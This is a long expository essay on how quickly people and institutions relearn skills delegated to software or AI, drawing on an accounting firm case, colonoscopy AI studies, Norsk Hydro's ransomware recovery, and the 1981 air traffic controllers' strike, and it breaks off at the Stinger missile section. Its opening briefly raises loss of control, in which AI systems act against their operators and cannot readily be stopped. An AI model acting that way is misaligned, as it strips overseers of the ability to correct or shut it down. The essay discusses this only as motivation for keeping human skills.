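# How Fast Societies Can Relearn Skills They Have Delegated

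## What relearning a delegated skill involves, and why its speed matters

Delegation means handing a task to a machine, software, an AI system or an outside supplier, so that the people who used to do it stop practising it. A driver delegates navigation by letting a satellite navigator pick the route, and a government delegates shipbuilding by letting its last shipyard close and buying ships abroad. Skills fade without practice, a process researchers call deskilling. Relearning means that a person, an organization or a whole society regains the ability to do something it could once do unaided. People have had to relearn skills in wartime, under embargoes and when a company dropped a piece of software.

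The speed of relearning has become a question about AI because people now hand AI systems work that takes humans years to learn. If such a system failed, the harm would depend largely on how long it took people to take over the work. Speed also matters before any failure. AI safety researchers worry about loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can readily stop or correct them. An operator who could run a power grid by hand within a week can switch off a suspect system and cope without it, but one who would need five years probably can't, however good the off switch is. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, treats this as a strategic matter and argues that a society that wants to keep power over its critical systems has to deliberately maintain some human technical skills.

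### Two arguments about reversibility

Writers on dependence tend to start from one of two positions. Some hold that people who stop doing a task can't take it back, so handing work to AI is irreversible. Others hold that societies under pressure have regained lost abilities faster than experts expected, so undoing dependence on AI would be difficult but possible.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a version of the one-way argument in a 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*. He estimated that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, because things fall apart otherwise. Grades, accolades and Nobel prizes all reward effort that society needs. If machines remove the need, Russell thinks, that culture of learning might "decay very rapidly unless we take steps to avoid it". He is describing a strong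 tendency, but he leaves room for a society that decides to go on teaching.

A harder version comes from three electrical engineers, Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. They write human capability as a number *H* between 0 and 1, and the share of work that people delegate as *D*, and they let capability change over time like this:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

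The first term is learning, at a rate α, and the second is forgetting, which has a rate β and grows with delegation. The one-way argument depends on the learning term, which is proportional to *H* + ε, where ε is a small allowance (0.01) for what schooling can teach from scratch. People with hardly any skill left therefore learn hardly anything, even after the AI has gone and *D* is zero. Park and colleagues conclude from this that ten years of delegation would take "centuries of sustained AI-free practice" to undo.

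Park and colleagues' own equation doesn't support a recovery time of centuries. With α at 0.05, they say in one place that capability takes about 2,000 time units to climb from zero to half, and in another they give a recovery time of 77.8. Solving the equation gives about 92 units from zero and about 78 from a starting capability of 0.01. The figure of 2,000 equals 1/(αε), which assumes that relearning continues at its initial slow rate, but in the model each bit of regained skill makes the next easier to regain. Capability also falls slowly. With β also at 0.05, a value within the range they tested, full delegation takes about 92 units to reduce capability from 1 to 0.01, so the climb back to half takes slightly less time than the fall. Other settings would give different results, and nobody has measured the right ones. Park and colleagues acknowledge that current evidence supports their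 decay rates but not their predictions about thresholds or recovery.

A society that lets a skill decline almost to nothing could plausibly spend a long time relearning it before seeing much improvement. This claim about starting points is all that remains of the one-way argument, and it is much weaker than the claim that the loss is irreversible.

The reversible view is harder to attribute to anyone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026), by a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, comes closest to defending it. Jedlička criticizes scenarios of gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people, for counting only the feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that societies notice these changes and push back, so their paths may branch or reverse. But the mechanisms he lists, such as public interpretation, mobilization, institutional lock-in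 and psychological resistance, bear on whether people would want to take work back. He doesn't include relearning, and lock-in makes reversal harder. One of his historical examples is the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812. They rebelled while they could still do the work by hand. People who had delegated a task for a generation would have a similar grievance but would no longer know how to do the work.

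Elsewhere, the optimistic view is often assumed or mentioned in passing, but seldom argued at length. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on the training of doctors, describes deskilling as, in principle, the easiest of three harms to put right, because teachers can reinstate the practice that AI displaced. Jacob Sherson, who directs a centre for hybrid intelligence at Aarhus University, says in *The AI Deskilling Paradox* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) that people can design their use of AI around reskilling. In *AI Debris* (2026), the management researcher Frimpong reports that organizations often believe capability will return by itself once they withdraw a system. He disagrees, because removing a system does not restore the staff, know-how or confidence it displaced. The best evidence for the optimistic view is the historical record of recoveries, which is mostly found outside the writing on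 AI.

### Three stores of skill

A society keeps a skill in practised people, in documents and tools, and in organizations that train newcomers. Both arguments leave out these distinctions. Practised people matter most for tacit knowledge, the know-how that they have but cannot fully write down. Documents and tools preserve the rest, including much that no individual remembers. Training organizations hold little of the skill beyond what their instructors know, but they let one competent person teach many others.

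Suppose nearly everyone in a country has switched from manual cars to automatics. If the people who used to drive manuals are badly out of practice, but the cars are still available and driving schools still teach the clutch, most of those drivers would stall a few times and be on the road the same afternoon. If only the schools have stopped teaching manual driving, a mother who remembers how can teach her son in an empty car park over a few weekends. If only the cars are gone, the country can import them, and it will still have drivers and instructors.

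If a country lost all three stores, somebody would have to get hold of a manual gearbox, work out from the parts what the third pedal does, learn to use it by stalling, and become good enough to teach others. Each step can begin only after the one before it is finished. Losing all three therefore differs in kind from losing one, which the country could refill from the other two.

The point also weakens Park and colleagues' analogy between delegation and the history of *Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids. Because its host supplied what it needed, its genome shrank irreversibly over 200 million years or more, from about 4,300 genes to about 580. Unlike the bacterium, a society usually has libraries and neighbours to learn from. Park and colleagues partly concede this when they recommend training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships to keep ε, the capacity to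 relearn from almost nothing, above roughly 0.10. In their model, ε determines how slow recovery is, and it represents stores of knowledge that people can choose to maintain.

Russell's worry also applies here, because his trillion person-years went into training, which a society has to repeat with every generation. Books can sit on a shelf for a century, but a training organization that stops taking on newcomers soon starts losing its instructors to retirement.

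### Rusty experts and beginners

*AI as Teammate* defines deskilling as the atrophy, through sustained disuse, of a skill the learner once had, and observes that each separate act of delegation may be reasonable. Never-skilling happens to newcomers, who fail to acquire the skill because the machine already does the work they would have learned on. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), describes how this happens. In many fields people build expertise by doing narrow, repetitive tasks, and firms are most likely to give those tasks to AI agents first. Junior staff then miss the experience that would have developed their judgement. Matt Beane, who studies work and technology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, sees the same split in software, where senior engineers get faster with AI while younger ones lose the collaboration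 with experts that they learn from.

The two losses call for different remedies, since a person who has forgotten needs practice and a person who never learned needs a teacher. They also differ in how quickly the remedy works. Hermann Ebbinghaus, the German psychologist who began the experimental study of memory, published a way to measure this in 1885. He memorized lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and then timed how long he took to learn them again. Psychologists call the reduction "savings":

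$$\text{savings} = \frac{T_{\text{first}} - T_{\text{again}}}{T_{\text{first}}}$$

Suppose a typist once needed 100 hours of practice to reach sixty words a minute, and after ten idle years needs 30 hours to get back there. Relearning takes her 70 per cent less practice, a reduction known as savings. This measure detects knowledge that an ordinary test misses, because on her first day back she may type hardly better than a beginner. In a study of school Spanish published in 1984, Harry Bahrick found that people still retained a good part of what they had learned decades after their last lesson.

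Several things probably make relearning a skill faster than learning it the first time. People mostly lose fluency first and keep their underlying knowledge of the task for longer. A rusty expert also remembers what a good result looks like, so she can catch mistakes that a beginner would need someone else to point out. And she knows which parts were hard, so she practises those.

How much of a skill remains depends on the skill and on how long it goes unused. Park and colleagues fitted a forgetting rate of 0.2 per cent a month to airline pilots who rely on autopilots and 2 per cent a week to doctors who use AI in colonoscopies. They also assume that institutions retain much less than individuals do. In their model, a person with a generous residue (ε of 0.25) recovers in 28 time units, against 77.8 for an institution with almost none. They chose those residues rather than measuring them,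 so the ratio is only illustrative. The direction still seems right, because when a team breaks up, each member retains some of her own skill, but no one member retains the routine of who does what and who checks whom, so it has to be worked out again.

People who never had a skill have no earlier learning to speed them up. A workforce of rusty experts can therefore recover quickly, but thirty years later, when those experts have retired and their successors have only ever supervised the machine, the workforce has to learn at a beginner's pace. *Position* describes a further difficulty, supersession, in which AI systems develop capabilities beyond those of any human expert. People cannot relearn skills that no human ever had, so the precedents offer no guide for that part of the work.

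It is also hard to know in advance which kind of workforce an organization has. *AI as Teammate* ranks deskilling as the most visible of its three harms, because learners do worse on assessments they used to pass. That holds for medical trainees, who are assessed regularly. In most workplaces nobody tests people without their tools, and Sherson expects the damage to be visible only in hindsight. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, which is that people who rely on AI may still perform acceptably in routine conditions while becoming less able to handle disruption or harder problems. This is latent deskilling, a loss that nobody notices while the automation keeps working.

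### Four measures of recovery

To compare an accounts office with a wartime aircraft industry one needs the same yardsticks for both. Four will do for every case.

The time to first usable output runs from the day the delegated service stops to the day people first produce something that serves the purpose without it, even if they produce little and do it clumsily. It includes the weeks managers spend deciding what to do before any training starts, because in an emergency that delay matters as much as any other.

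The time to the former level runs from the same day until output is back where it was. The two times can differ widely. In the equation above, a society that starts at a capability of 0.01 needs about 78 time units to reach half of full capability and about 121 to reach nine-tenths. The former level can mean either what people managed before they delegated the task or what the machine was producing when it stopped. After years of automation the second may be far higher, so a country could regain everything its clerks could do in 1990 and still fall well short of what it now depends on.

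Cost covers money, materials and the people taken away from other work. Quality covers errors, accidents and defects, judged by the standard that applied before the skill was lost. Both belong alongside the recovery times because managers can make a recovery look faster by hiring three people for every job or by letting mistakes through.

People can recover a skill by one measure but not by others. Endoscopists who had got used to AI assistance kept examining patients when they worked without it, so their time to first usable output was zero. But their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4 per cent, down from 28.4 per cent before they got used to the assistance. Counting only completed examinations would not have revealed this loss.

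Often nobody collects the figures. From 2014 to 2017, Amazon developed a tool that scored job applicants, then abandoned it because the company could not reliably remove the tool's bias against women. Journalists reported the bias in detail, but Frimpong found no independently verified account of how Amazon's recruiters worked afterwards, or whether three years of exposure to the scores had affected their judgement. The company went on hiring people, so the first measure is known, but the other three are not.

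## An accounting team that lost its software, and people who lost their AI tools

In 2015 a Finnish company switched off a program that had handled one of its hardest accounting jobs for years, and its accountants found they could no longer do the job themselves. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues first reported the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), and knew of no earlier study of workers in that position. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account. The company, known by the pseudonym AccComp, had nearly 1,000 employees and kept the books of other firms, including energy companies with large and complicated assets.

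### The job the software did

Companies spread the cost of fixed assets, such as machines and buildings, over the years they use them, which is called depreciation. In Finland, a company has to calculate depreciation separately for its accounts and its tax return, and the two amounts often differ. Suppose a firm buys a machine for €100,000, writes off €10,000 of it in the first year's accounts and deducts €25,000 from its taxable income. An accountant then has to record the €15,000 difference, allocate it to the right asset and track it in later years. If nobody does, the differences build up and become hard to trace. The law and the tax office give little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mostly by doing it.

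AccComp's program reduced this to data entry. An accountant entered an asset's cost and chose a depreciation method, and the program calculated both schedules, allocated the differences and filled in a report that matched the tax office's own form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. The program followed fixed rules and was not AI in today's sense. It was in use for over a decade according to the 2018 paper, but from 2008 to 2015 according to the 2023 paper, and seven years is probably the better figure.

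### Why nobody saw the skill fade

Neither the tax office nor the auditors complained about the program's reports, so the accountants stopped checking them, although they remained legally responsible for the contents. They could press a key to see how the program had reached a figure, but they rarely did. AccComp made one accountant, the "key user", responsible for attending the vendor's courses and teaching the others. One of the others recalled not paying attention, since the program would handle any change in the law anyway. Managers saw that the program saved time and never tested anyone's knowledge.

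Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call this latent deskilling. The program's reliability hid the deskilling, because occasional mistakes would have forced the accountants to maintain the knowledge needed to catch them.

Management dropped the program to bring all accounting into one standard system, without realizing how much the program did. The accountants asked for features in the replacement but couldn't list everything they needed, because they no longer knew all the steps the old program had carried out. One accountant said people had discussed one of those steps, the allocation of depreciation differences, as a "luxury feature" and decided to leave it out. The key user, unhappy with the decision to drop the program, left the company soon afterwards and took much of the remaining expertise along.

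AccComp kept producing balance sheets, but they were wrong. Some months after the switch, clients and the tax office began asking why the figures didn't match. One accountant recalled that it took a year to discover the problem, and according to the 2018 paper, two years of allocations were missing.

Something similar may be happening with AI. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), staff who used AI to plan cancer radiotherapy described near misses that they had never connected with fading skills.

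### How the accountants relearned the work

The accountants began with the old program's offline version, which still held the records of long-standing clients, and compared its past results with their own calculations. They also copied the program's tax report into a spreadsheet and worked backwards from the figures to the rules that had produced them. This was enough for some of the simpler cases. For the rest, they read the program's manual, the tax regulations and the professional literature, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law.

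The company then organized workshops around example cases and sent the accountants on courses run by the chamber of commerce. This time attendance was compulsory. The team also wrote its own manuals so that the knowledge would no longer depend on one person. For the hardest cases, AccComp bought help from the vendor whose software it had just dropped. The vendor's consultants used a spreadsheet model to find the missing differences and produced correct tax reports. An accountant said AccComp would otherwise have faced sanctions.

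By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the team's skills were clearly improving. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues do not say when the team was back at its former level or how much the recovery cost. It did take staff time. One experienced accountant who had mainly done basic bookkeeping now spent most of her days on fixed assets.

Two years is a long time for a single task, given that the firm still had the documents, could hire teachers, and had a unit director who was highly proficient in the work. Much of the delay came before relearning started, while nobody knew there was anything to relearn. The work also follows the tax year, and some of its trickier cases are rare, so the accountants probably had few chances to practise.

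The team included an expert who was out of practice and an accountant who was close to a beginner. The near-beginner had joined at about the time the program arrived. According to the 2018 paper, she had never had the manual skill; according to the 2023 paper, she knew the standard cases but not the finer points. Neither paper compares how fast she learned with how fast her experienced colleague recovered, which would be very useful to know.

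After the relearning, AccComp still tried to add some automatic functions to the new system, while keeping more of the know-how within the team. The accountants' manager was glad the team had regained the competence, but he thought margins in outsourced accounting were too thin for so much manual work. A company with such thin margins has little reason to keep practicing a skill once the immediate trouble is over.

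All this evidence comes from one firm. The researchers interviewed 16 people, but only three in the 2018 study had worked with both systems, and according to the 2023 paper, four had lost skill themselves. The interviewees described their abilities from memory, and nobody tested them. The researchers found the case by accident, while asking about automation in general. A firm that dropped its software and coped without trouble would have given them nothing to investigate, so AccComp may have had a rougher time than most. On the other hand, AccComp had a vendor to call and a tax office that sent questions, whereas Norsk Hydro, the aluminium producer hit by a cyberattack in 2019, had to run plants by hand at once.

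### Measuring the loss when AI is withdrawn

The most discussed evidence about AI itself comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that might become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced a system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The date of the examination determined whether the system was on or off. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the system was introduced, then compared unaided examinations from the three months before AI with unaided ones from the three months after. The share that found at least one adenoma, or precancerous growth, fell from 28.4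 per cent of 795 examinations before AI to 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. Patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, and nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking. Critics also point out that two other measures, adenomas per examination and advanced adenomas, did not fall significantly. This last objection is weaker than it sounds, because adenomas per examination dropped from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about a fifth, the same proportion as the headline figure, and it only just misses statistical significance. Advanced adenomas didn't drop at all, but they were so rare that the study could easily have missed a change.

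Workload deserves more attention from critics than it gets, because the centres suddenly became much busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of similar length. Hurried doctors would find fewer adenomas with or without AI. Consistent with this, examinations done with AI in the same months found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than the doctors had found unaided before the system arrived. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom it had already deskilled. Both explanations fit the figures, so it remains unclear how much skill the doctors lost.

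How fast the doctors could recover also depends on what they lost. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without assistance. If so, they still knew what an adenoma looked like but had grown used to having AI help them look for one. Their attention could plausibly recover in days, much faster than they could relearn lost knowledge.

*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a randomized experiment that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran with nearly 1,000 high-school students. One group practised mathematics with a chatbot that would supply answers, a second with a tutor version designed to make them work on the problem, and a third without AI. The students had only four 90-minute sessions, according to Park and colleagues. During practice, the chatbot group scored 48 per cent better than the group without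 AI, and the tutor group 127 per cent better. In the exam, which everyone took without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 per cent worse than the group that had practised without it. The tutor group did about as well as that group, despite its large lead in practice.

Park and colleagues fitted one of their forgetting rates to the chatbot group's result and attributed the fast decay to weakly consolidated knowledge. But the students were practising material they were supposed to be learning, so most of the shortfall is probably skill they never acquired. That would make the result a small case of never-skilling and a poor guide to how quickly people forget.

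*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a trial in which the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group had the most trouble with questions about finding errors in code.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) comes closer to testing the withdrawal of a tool. Participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI for help, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzles a minute, about 11 per cent fewer than the 3.86 solved by those who hadn't. But participants chose whether to ask, and people who find puzzles hard are more likely to want help.

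Some people do better after losing their AI than they did before they had it. Tsipursky also describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose AI suggested replies during live conversations. They resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour with it, and kept part of that gain when the system went down. Tsipursky tentatively suggests that agents are still practising when they edit a suggestion and see how the customer reacts, unlike students who copy a solution. The results for the tutor version of the mathematics chatbot fit this explanation. Even so, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that assistants that hold back answers have been able to prevent skill loss but have yet to produce better results than practice without AI.

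### Looking for the return of the skill

These experiments stop at the first unaided test, so they can't show how long recovery takes. Few studies go further. The closest to measuring recovery time is a Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This is a rougher measure than counting those that found adenomas, because it relies on the doctor's estimate of size.

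| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | Unaided, while using AI on other days | Unaided, after AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | not measured |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | 28.3% | not measured | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 less experienced | 31.9% | not measured | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors performed almost the same at the end as at the start. The less experienced doctors seem to have improved, but the difference nearly disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The less experienced doctors also gained well over a year of experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

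Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and wear off once the AI is gone, which would reconcile the two studies. The experienced doctors' examinations in the last phase came, on average, only about four months after their examinations with AI, so any recovery would have been quick. But the Norwegian trial never tested the doctors unaided during the AI period, and they may not have lost any skill. AI also hadn't raised the experienced doctors' detection rate, which suggests that they weren't relying on it much. The figures make a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely in this group, though they can't exclude a loss of roughly five percentage points.

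Two other colonoscopy studies leave the same gap, since neither involves a skill that faded and returned. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) included only six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later did better in their own examinations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of clinical reasoning and AI, found direct evidence of deskilling in just one study, the Polish one.

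Outside medicine, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German technical institute three times over six months, with 21 to 36 people in each round. The share using AI daily rose from 52 to 96 per cent. Participants kept their access to AI throughout, and the researchers consider six months too short to show whether changes in skill reverse.

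So the claim that practice would readily restore a skill lost to AI is still mostly an inference from older kinds of skill loss. Testing it would require measuring the same people's unaided performance before they use AI, while they depend on it, and repeatedly after it is gone. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without it. Such a trial could provide all these measurements if the periods without AI were long enough for a lost skill to return.

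## Calling back retirees and emergency staff

AccComp's accountants had about two years to relearn their work. In a sudden emergency, managers look first for people who can already do the job, such as retirees, supervisors who used to do it, or staff who do something similar elsewhere. These temporary workers are called a surge workforce. In the five episodes below, surge workers often arrived within days. In most of the episodes, though, lost skill caused less of the trouble than people first thought.

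### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

At around midnight on 19 March 2019, ransomware began encrypting files on the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries. Criminals had installed the program, which locks data until the victim pays for a key. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* reports that the attack damaged 500 servers and 2,700 PCs. Staff took the whole network offline to stop the spread. Hydro refused to pay and rebuilt its systems from scratch while the plants managed without them.

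The attack barely affected some of Hydro's divisions. A day later, the company reported normal production in energy and in bauxite and alumina, the raw materials for aluminium. Primary Metal, which makes the aluminium, also produced as usual, but with more manual work. Rolled Products had limited trouble. But several plants stopped in Extruded Solutions, which pushes hot metal through shaped dies to make products such as window frames and car parts. Hydro's *Update on cyber attacks March 21* put that division at about half of normal capacity. Later updates grouped three of its units together and reported separately on the fourth, Building Systems, which was the slowest to recover.

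| Hydro's update of | Three other extrusion units | Building Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 70–80% | almost at a standstill |
| 27 March | "approaching normal levels" | 20% |
| 28 March | 80–85% | 40–50% |
| 1 April | 85% | about 60% |
| 5 April | about 90% | about 75% |

Most of the company therefore had usable output from the first day, and Building Systems did after about a week. These percentages measure only production. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack April 12* said that the first-quarter results would be late because reporting, billing and invoicing had fallen behind, and that near-normal output was taking a lot of extra effort from employees.

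In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, two executives explained part of the difference between Hydro's divisions. The factories' production equipment was not directly connected to the company's IT platform, so most factories could keep going for a while. Norwegian regulations required the hydropower stations to be completely separate from the platform. The rest of the difference probably comes from what each division makes. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, whereas an extrusion plant makes parts to order. Hydro had more than 50,000 dies, and at its plant in Cressona, Pennsylvania, technicians who couldn't see the orders didn't know what to make. Managers asked customers to resend their orders by text or personal email, printed them using old computers from the storeroom, and had idle salespeople carry the paper to the machines.

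The sales manager at an extrusion plant in Lichtervelde, Belgium, distrusted the IT system and printed out all the orders every Monday. The attack came on a Tuesday, and his plant carried on almost as normal, so the other extrusion plants probably lacked information more than skill.

The workforce had lost some skills, however. Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of communications, said that some machines were so automated that nobody in the workforce had experience of running them by hand, and that retirees came back to offer theirs. Other accounts describe retirees doing simpler work. Briggs, in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, written for Microsoft, describes volunteers who knew the old paper system. BloombergQuint mentions pensioners at Magnor, east of Oslo, who helped print and sort orders. None of these accounts gives the number of retirees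 who came or the day they started.

The retirees could help keep a production line moving, but they couldn't rebuild a computer network, so Molland is probably right not to go as far as newspaper headlines like "Hydro saved by the pensioners". Three weeks after the attack, Hydro had four working PCs in all of the United States, and Molland says most of the group had to work for six to eight weeks as if it had no computers.

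The retirees joined a manual fallback, a way of working without the automated system. Much of it depended on paper. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) judged in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, written for the research organization MITRE, that manual operation and offline documents were critical to limiting the damage. Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* describes a team in Hamburg whose emergency plan helped greatly, especially the lists of 16,000 spare parts that the team had printed months earlier. In Britain, technical staff improvised by drawing plans with pencil and ruler and faxing them to customers.

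Hydro estimated that the first week cost 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner. Hydro's *Fourth quarter 2019 firm response in weak markets* gives 650 to 750 million for the full year, so nearly half of the cost fell in the first week, while Hydro was still setting up its fallback. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority later put the documented losses at more than 800 million. The company reported no safety incidents in its early updates. Molland concluded that Hydro had removed "a few too many buttons" and that restoring some manual controls made sense.

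### The American air traffic controllers' strike, 1981

On 3 August 1981, nearly 12,300 American air traffic controllers went on strike. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and then dismissed about 11,400 of them. Their employer, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), was left with about 4,200 of its 16,375 qualified and trainee controllers. The episode is useful because the government lost most of a skilled workforce within days and then had to train a new one, although the strikers themselves hadn't lost their skills.

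About 3,000 supervisors went back to controlling traffic, and they were useful immediately because they knew the civilian system. Military controllers began arriving soon after the strike started. Time's *Turbulence in the Tower* reported that about 500 of them, from an available pool of 10,000, had rushed to major air centres, and the armed forces eventually lent about 800. One official recalled to KENW (2021), a public radio station, that they also looked for retirees and rushed students through training. No source gives a number for the retirees.

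Planes kept flying from the first day of the strike, although accounts differ on how many. KENW reports that nearly half of all scheduled flights flew by that evening, while the FAA's figure of about 35 per cent grounded implies that nearly two-thirds flew. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Air Traffic Control System*, an investigation conducted in August and September 1981, found that the system could handle 75 to 83 per cent of the airline traffic scheduled before the strike.

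The remaining controllers, supervisors and military staff numbered about 8,000, half the size of the old workforce. They could handle around four-fifths of the airline traffic partly because the FAA made the job easier. It had airlines cancel about half of their peak-hour flights at 22 major airports, spaced aircraft up to 30 miles apart and barred small planes from flying on instruments. The old workforce may also have been larger than necessary, as the FAA believed before the strike. The smaller staff also worked long hours with little holiday.

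The FAA lifted the last of the special restrictions in December 1983, but restoring the workforce took much longer. McLure (1986) gave Congress the figures for its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), in *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities*. The number of fully qualified controllers fell from 13,200 before the strike to about 3,400 just after it. By September 1985 it had risen to about 8,300, so the FAA had made up half of the loss in four years.

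It managed that only by shortening the training. Controllers used to need four or five years to qualify fully, and waiving the promotion rules cut this by about half. Even so, GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1986) found that only about half of the new recruits got through the academy and the training at their facilities. The FAA blamed this mainly on having fewer applicants with aviation experience. The hardest posts filled most slowly. After four years, the New York Center, which handles en-route traffic over a crowded region, had replaced 57 of the 243 fully qualified controllers it had lost.

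The shortage lasted long after the emergency. In May 1987, GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1987) still found fewer fully qualified controllers than before the strike. By October 1991, GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991) put the total workforce only 4 per cent below a new, higher goal of about 18,300, though some of the busiest facilities were well below their standard. The replacements restored most flights within weeks, and the FAA restored traffic within about two and a half years, but restoring the number of fully qualified controllers took at least six.

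Quality is harder to judge. NTSB's 1983 *Safety Recommendation(s) A-83-35 through -43* reported that the air traffic control system was handling about as much traffic as before the strike with about half the workforce. The board called the system safe because few accidents since the strike had involved air traffic control. But it also found that controllers left many errors unreported, as they had before the strike, so nobody could use the error figures to compare the new controllers with the old. Supervisors were still directing traffic nearly full-time instead of supervising, and the high morale of the first months was fading. Three years later the Flight Safety Foundation, which GAO had asked for an opinion, concluded that the system was less safe than before the strike.

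Thousands of trained controllers were meanwhile doing other work. Congress considered rehiring some of them in 1986, but in a GAO survey, over 60 per cent of the existing workforce and 85 per cent of managers at the largest facilities opposed it. GAO also didn't know how long retraining and recertification would take. A surge workforce can therefore be smaller than the number of living experts, because employers and colleagues must be willing to take them back.

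### Retired clinicians in the COVID-19 pandemic

In March 2020 British regulators gave temporary registration to thousands of doctors and nurses who had recently retired or left practice. About 40,000 clinicians applied to return to the National Health Service, according to newspaper reports at the end of that year. Some 30,000 were eligible, and 5,000, or one in eight applicants, had jobs by July.

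A lack of skill can't explain most of that gap, since the health service had judged 30,000 people fit to return. Retired clinicians belonged to the age groups most likely to die of the disease, so many could safely work only by telephone. Employers also had to check each person's identity, record and health, then match them to a local vacancy. Hospitals postponed routine operations, which freed their own staff. In much of the country, the first wave also put less pressure on beds than planners had feared.

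The scarce skill was intensive care nursing, and a retired family doctor could not supply it at short notice. London's temporary Nightingale hospital, designed for up to 4,000 patients, treated 54 in the first wave. The *Guardian* reported that the hospital had turned away some patients for lack of staff, while thousands of volunteers were waiting for a call. So the number of people who offered to return was a poor measure of how many intensive care beds the service could open.

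Retirees were better suited to giving vaccinations the following winter, because the task was simple and many of them had done it for years. But some gave up on applying when they had to submit as many as 21 documents, including proof of training in preventing radicalization. The government dropped some of these requirements in January 2021. If it had kept a reserve list, it could have checked people years earlier.

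### New Jersey's appeal for COBOL programmers

COBOL is a programming language from 1959 that many banks and governments still use. On 4 April 2020 New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, asked for volunteers who knew it. The state's unemployment office ran on mainframes more than 40 years old, and about 362,000 people had claimed benefits in two weeks, compared with fewer than 10,000 in the week before those two. Reporters presented the appeal as a story about lost knowledge, in which the machines were failing and the people who understood them had retired.

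The historian of technology Mar Hicks disputed this account later in 2020. Hicks reported that the old COBOL programs had kept working and that the failures came from the newer website where people filed claims, which was written in Java. Staff also had to review many claims, for instance when an applicant had worked in two states or made a mistake on the form. COBOL programmers could not have helped people who couldn't load the website or get through by telephone.

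Even if Hicks is right, the old systems probably deserve some of the blame. In late March Congress had added a weekly supplement and extended benefits to self-employed people, and states had to build these rules into their systems or work around them. The economist Michael Navarrete later found that consumer spending fell further in states whose benefit systems used COBOL, which he put down to slower payments. Those states may also have been short of money and staff, so the language itself may be only partly responsible.

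In New Jersey, the immediate bottleneck was the capacity of the website and the claims office. Knowledge of COBOL mattered for changing the rules, but even an expert would have needed time to understand decades of alterations to the state's programs. The people who already understood them were former employees of the unemployment office. It is unclear how many volunteers ever worked on the code.

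### Restarting the Stinger missile

The Stinger is a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States sent Ukraine large numbers of Stingers and needed to replace them. In April, Greg Hayes, chief executive of the manufacturer, Raytheon, told investors that the Pentagon hadn't bought a Stinger for about 18 years. The US Army ordered more in May, with delivery expected in 2026.

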